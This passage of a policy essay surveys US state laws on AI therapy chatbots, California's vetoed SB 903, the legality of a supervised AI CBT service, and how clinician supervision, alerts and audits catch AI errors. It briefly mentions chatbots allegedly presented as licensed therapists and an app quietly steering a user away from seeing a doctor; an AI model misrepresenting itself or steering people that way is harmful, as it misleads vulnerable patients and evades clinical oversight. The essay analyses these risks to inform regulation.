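| What the law bans | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts; AI that talks therapeutically with a professional's clients | AI programmed to provide professional care; claims that AI can provide it | Selling users' data; unlabelled advertisements; using what people type to target most advertisements |
| What a clinician may delegate | Scheduling, billing, notes and tracking progress; treatment plans if the clinician reviews them | Administrative work only, including session notes that the clinician checks | No limit in this law |
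| Consent or disclosure | Written consent before AI is used on recorded sessions | No separate duty for AI | Notice that the chatbot is not human |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $10,000 | $15,000, with professional discipline for clinicians | $2,500, and a court can also take the company's gains |
| Main exemptions | Religious counselling, peer support, and self-help that doesn't claim to be therapy | Self-help that doesn't claim to be professional care | Scripted exercises, and tools that only connect people with a therapist |

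Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed with their own laws in 2026. Tennessee's bars companies from presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional.

Press reports disagree about how many states have banned AI therapy, partly because they count different things. Illinois and Nevada stop software from treating people, so they belong in any count of bans. Utah regulates mental health chatbots without banning them, so it belongs only in a broader count of states that regulate them. A state with a law about false claims might appear in either count. A comparison by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board lists Nevada and Utah together, though a company could sell a therapy chatbot in Utah but not in Nevada.

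### California's veto

In August 2026 California's legislature passed a more flexible bill, SB 903, by 74 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), the bill would have barred companies from advertising companion chatbots as therapy. A licensed professional would have had to review and approve any therapeutic decision, diagnosis or assessment of how urgently someone needed help that AI produced. Software could have talked to patients with the same approval, or without it if the FDA had approved or cleared the software for that use and it met federal privacy rules.

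Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that its restrictions were too broad, in particular because professionals would have had to approve routine screening decisions directly. He invited legislators to keep working on ways to preserve professional judgement.

He had a point about screening. Under the bill, software could give a patient a depression questionnaire, score it and send the result to a clinician, but could not use the score to rate how urgent the case was. A clinic with thousands of new patients would have needed staff to approve each of those ratings, including the obvious ones. But this was a reason to change only one part of the bill, and the veto also blocked the ban on selling companion chatbots as therapy. In 2025, California had already barred AI from posing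 as a licensed health professional, although the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903* (2026) noted that concerns remained.

Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care. It also prohibits AI from independently performing work reserved for licensed people and brings healthcare chatbots under California's medical confidentiality law.

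Much will depend on what "independently" means and on what happens to clinicians who disagree with the software. Newsom vetoed another bill, AB 2575, that would have protected clinicians who override its output. According to Nonalgorithmic, he objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards. The bill would also have limited a company's ability to defend itself by blaming a clinician for failing to override a bad output. His veto message did not discuss that provision.

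SB 903 would have protected a professional from discipline for a fault in software that an employer required her to use and that she could not control. Without such a rule, a therapist may have to answer for a system she didn't choose. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because she takes the blame when the machine fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

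### The case for these laws and against them

Professional bodies have led the campaigns for restrictions. In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warned people not to replace a qualified professional with generative chatbots or wellness apps, because the tools lack the evidence and regulation to ensure safety. Scott Parker of the California Psychological Association said in a California State Senate press release supporting SB 903 that a chatbot cannot provide the judgement, accountability and human connection that therapy needs. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, NASW-NV, the social workers' association that helped to get the state's law passed, points to companies that offered "therapy" without credentials or oversight.

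The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the psychologists' and family therapists' associations among SB 903's three sponsors. These groups represent people who could lose work to software, so their claims should be checked but not dismissed. The claim about accountability holds up best, because someone with a serious complaint about a therapist can take it to a board that will understand it. Claims about judgement will become outdated sooner, since models keep improving.

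The main argument against strict laws is that they limit access to care. There are far too few therapists, so requiring a licensed one for every client leaves many people with nobody to treat them. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* warns that the state could prematurely deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. ATA Action (2026), which lobbies for telemedicine companies, opposed SB 903 unless legislators amended it.

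They may also turn to something less suitable. After the Illinois law took effect, Slingshot AI blocked its app Ash there and told users that the state had banned apps like Ash while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. The company has an obvious interest in saying this, but the text of Nevada's law supports part of the complaint. ChatGPT is not "specifically programmed" to provide therapy, so Nevadans can discuss their depression with it as long as OpenAI doesn't call it a therapist. The law mostly removes products that were designed, and perhaps tested, for therapy. Researchers could find out whether people in strict states do switch to general chatbots by surveying residents of Illinois and its neighbours.

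Licensing could also conflict with free speech. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court refused to give professionals' speech less protection as a general category, though it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026), it sided with a Colorado counsellor who challenged a ban on talk therapy intended to change a minor's sexual orientation, holding that the ban, as applied to her conversations, discriminated between viewpoints.

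A company could cite *Chiles* to argue that talking to Owen about his mood is speech too. The comparison is imperfect, because Illinois restricts who may offer a service, as licensing laws have always done, without favouring one opinion over another. It is also unclear how far a chatbot's words count as speech. The Florida judge in the Character.AI case was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that they do. A ban on claims like "I am a licensed therapist" is much easier to defend than a ban on the conversation itself, since the First Amendment gives little protection to false advertising.

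These laws will have little effect unless someone enforces them. Illinois gave its professional regulator power to investigate and hold hearings, and Nevada gave a state health division power to sue. In *SB 903* (2026), California's Senate Committee on Appropriations expected the boards' costs to vary with the number of complaints, which suggests that boards would mostly wait for complaints. That works poorly when people don't notice the influence, because someone whom an app has gently talked out of seeing a doctor is unlikely to report it.

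States can act without a special law. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general used ordinary consumer protection powers to open an investigation into Meta and Character.AI for allegedly presenting chatbots as mental health tools.

### Would Unpacked be legal?

In Unpacked, Limbic's AI gives Medicare patients CBT by telephone while clinicians supervise. Federal permission may not be enough to make such a program legal in a given state. Illinois, for example, bars licensed professionals from letting AI "directly interact" with clients in therapeutic communication, and the Act contains no exception for clinicians who listen in or for products the FDA has allowed onto the market. If Limbic offered Unpacked there, a clinician could break the law even while supervising every call from start to finish.

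The Act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, but a company like Limbic would be unwise to rely on that omission. Since the limits on delegation apply to licensed professionals, the definition could be read as letting psychiatrists use AI without those limits. But the Act also says that only a licensed professional may conduct therapy, so the same reading would stop psychiatrists from doing therapy themselves. Legislators can hardly have intended that, and they probably meant to leave doctors to the state's medical laws.

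Nevada's ban would probably cover Unpacked too, since Limbic built it to deliver treatment and clinicians in the state may use AI only for administrative work. Utah would allow it with the required notices if Unpacked's voice system meets the definition of a mental health chatbot. In California, whether Unpacked is allowed may depend on whether an AI that clinicians can interrupt is working "independently".

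SB 903's exception for FDA-approved or cleared software would not have helped Limbic yet, because the TEMPO pilot is a decision not to enforce certain rules, not an approval or clearance. The exception might also have excluded the first fully authorized AI therapist. Such a product would probably go through the De Novo process, and the FDA "grants" De Novo requests, while it "approves" devices through premarket approval and "clears" them through 510(k). A court might have read the exception broadly enough to include De Novo products, but legislators who revive the bill should write "authorized" instead.

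Limbic could also argue, though weakly for now, that federal device law overrides the state bans. Congress blocked state requirements that differ from federal ones for the same device, but the FDA is choosing not to apply many of its requirements to Unpacked. The argument might be stronger after a full authorization, though Illinois could reply that it is regulating the practice of therapy, which the FDA has traditionally left to the states.

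### What does supervision catch?

Laws that allow supervised AI to treat people need to specify what the supervisor does. SB 903 would have required "review and approval" without limiting how many patients one professional could cover. A clinician can approve each message before the patient sees it, respond to live alerts, review sessions afterwards, or periodically audit a sample, and each method misses different things.

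Having a clinician approve every reply would take many hours and delay answers, even though it sounds like the safest option. Therabot's users each sent about 32 messages a week, so a clinician with 100 such patients would have about 3,200 replies to check every week. At half a minute each, that would take about 27 hours. Owen would also have to wait until morning for an answer to a message he wrote at eleven at night.

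She would also miss some errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to answer patients' messages using AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. Only one doctor caught all four, and the doctors sent at least a third of the faulty drafts unedited. Psychologists call this tendency to trust a machine's suggestions automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed was AI assistance. The most experienced rated 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. A mammogram has a correct reading, but most people would see nothing wrong with a reflection that leans slightly too hard towards abstinence.

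Live alerts save clinicians time by sending them only the conversations that software flags as worrying. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 conversations in a week involve real danger, and the software catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 2 per cent of the rest. The clinicians will get 18 true alerts and about 200 false ones. They may start to dismiss the alerts, as doctors do with warnings about drug prescriptions. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of those warnings. Nobody will look at the two dangerous conversations that the software missed unless another check picks them up.

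Reviewing sessions afterwards is too late to help in an emergency, but it could reveal that a patient is slowly getting worse. Clinicians are not naturally good at noticing this, even in their own clients. Hannan and colleagues (2005) asked therapists to predict how 550 clients would be doing at the end of treatment. The therapists predicted that only three would get worse, and were right about one of them. In fact, forty did. A statistical method that used clients' regular questionnaire scores identified far more of the forty than the therapists did. The clinician who supervises an AI therapist should therefore see every patient's scores over time, not just summaries of sessions that each seem to have gone well.

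A periodic audit is the slowest check, but the best way to find out which way a system steers people. An auditor with a thousand transcripts could count how often a chatbot ends a double-sided reflection on the half about change, or raises alcohol with people who came about sleep. A single conversation wouldn't reveal these patterns.

These checks suit different decisions. A clinician doesn't need to approve a suggestion that Owen ring Tom at six on Thursday, but she should examine him before treatment starts and personally approve a new treatment goal or any plan for a heavy drinker to cut down. Alerts can cover emergencies if enough people are on duty to answer them, and a state could test this by sending in simulated patients and timing the response. If a rule required only a licensed person's name on the account, one clinician could end up nominally in charge of 5,000 people.

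Supervisors also need the power to stop the software. If a clinician at a company like Limbic thinks a new version is pushing patients too hard, she should be able to pause it immediately for her own patients without risking her job. AB 2575 would have given clinicians in California some protection for such decisions.
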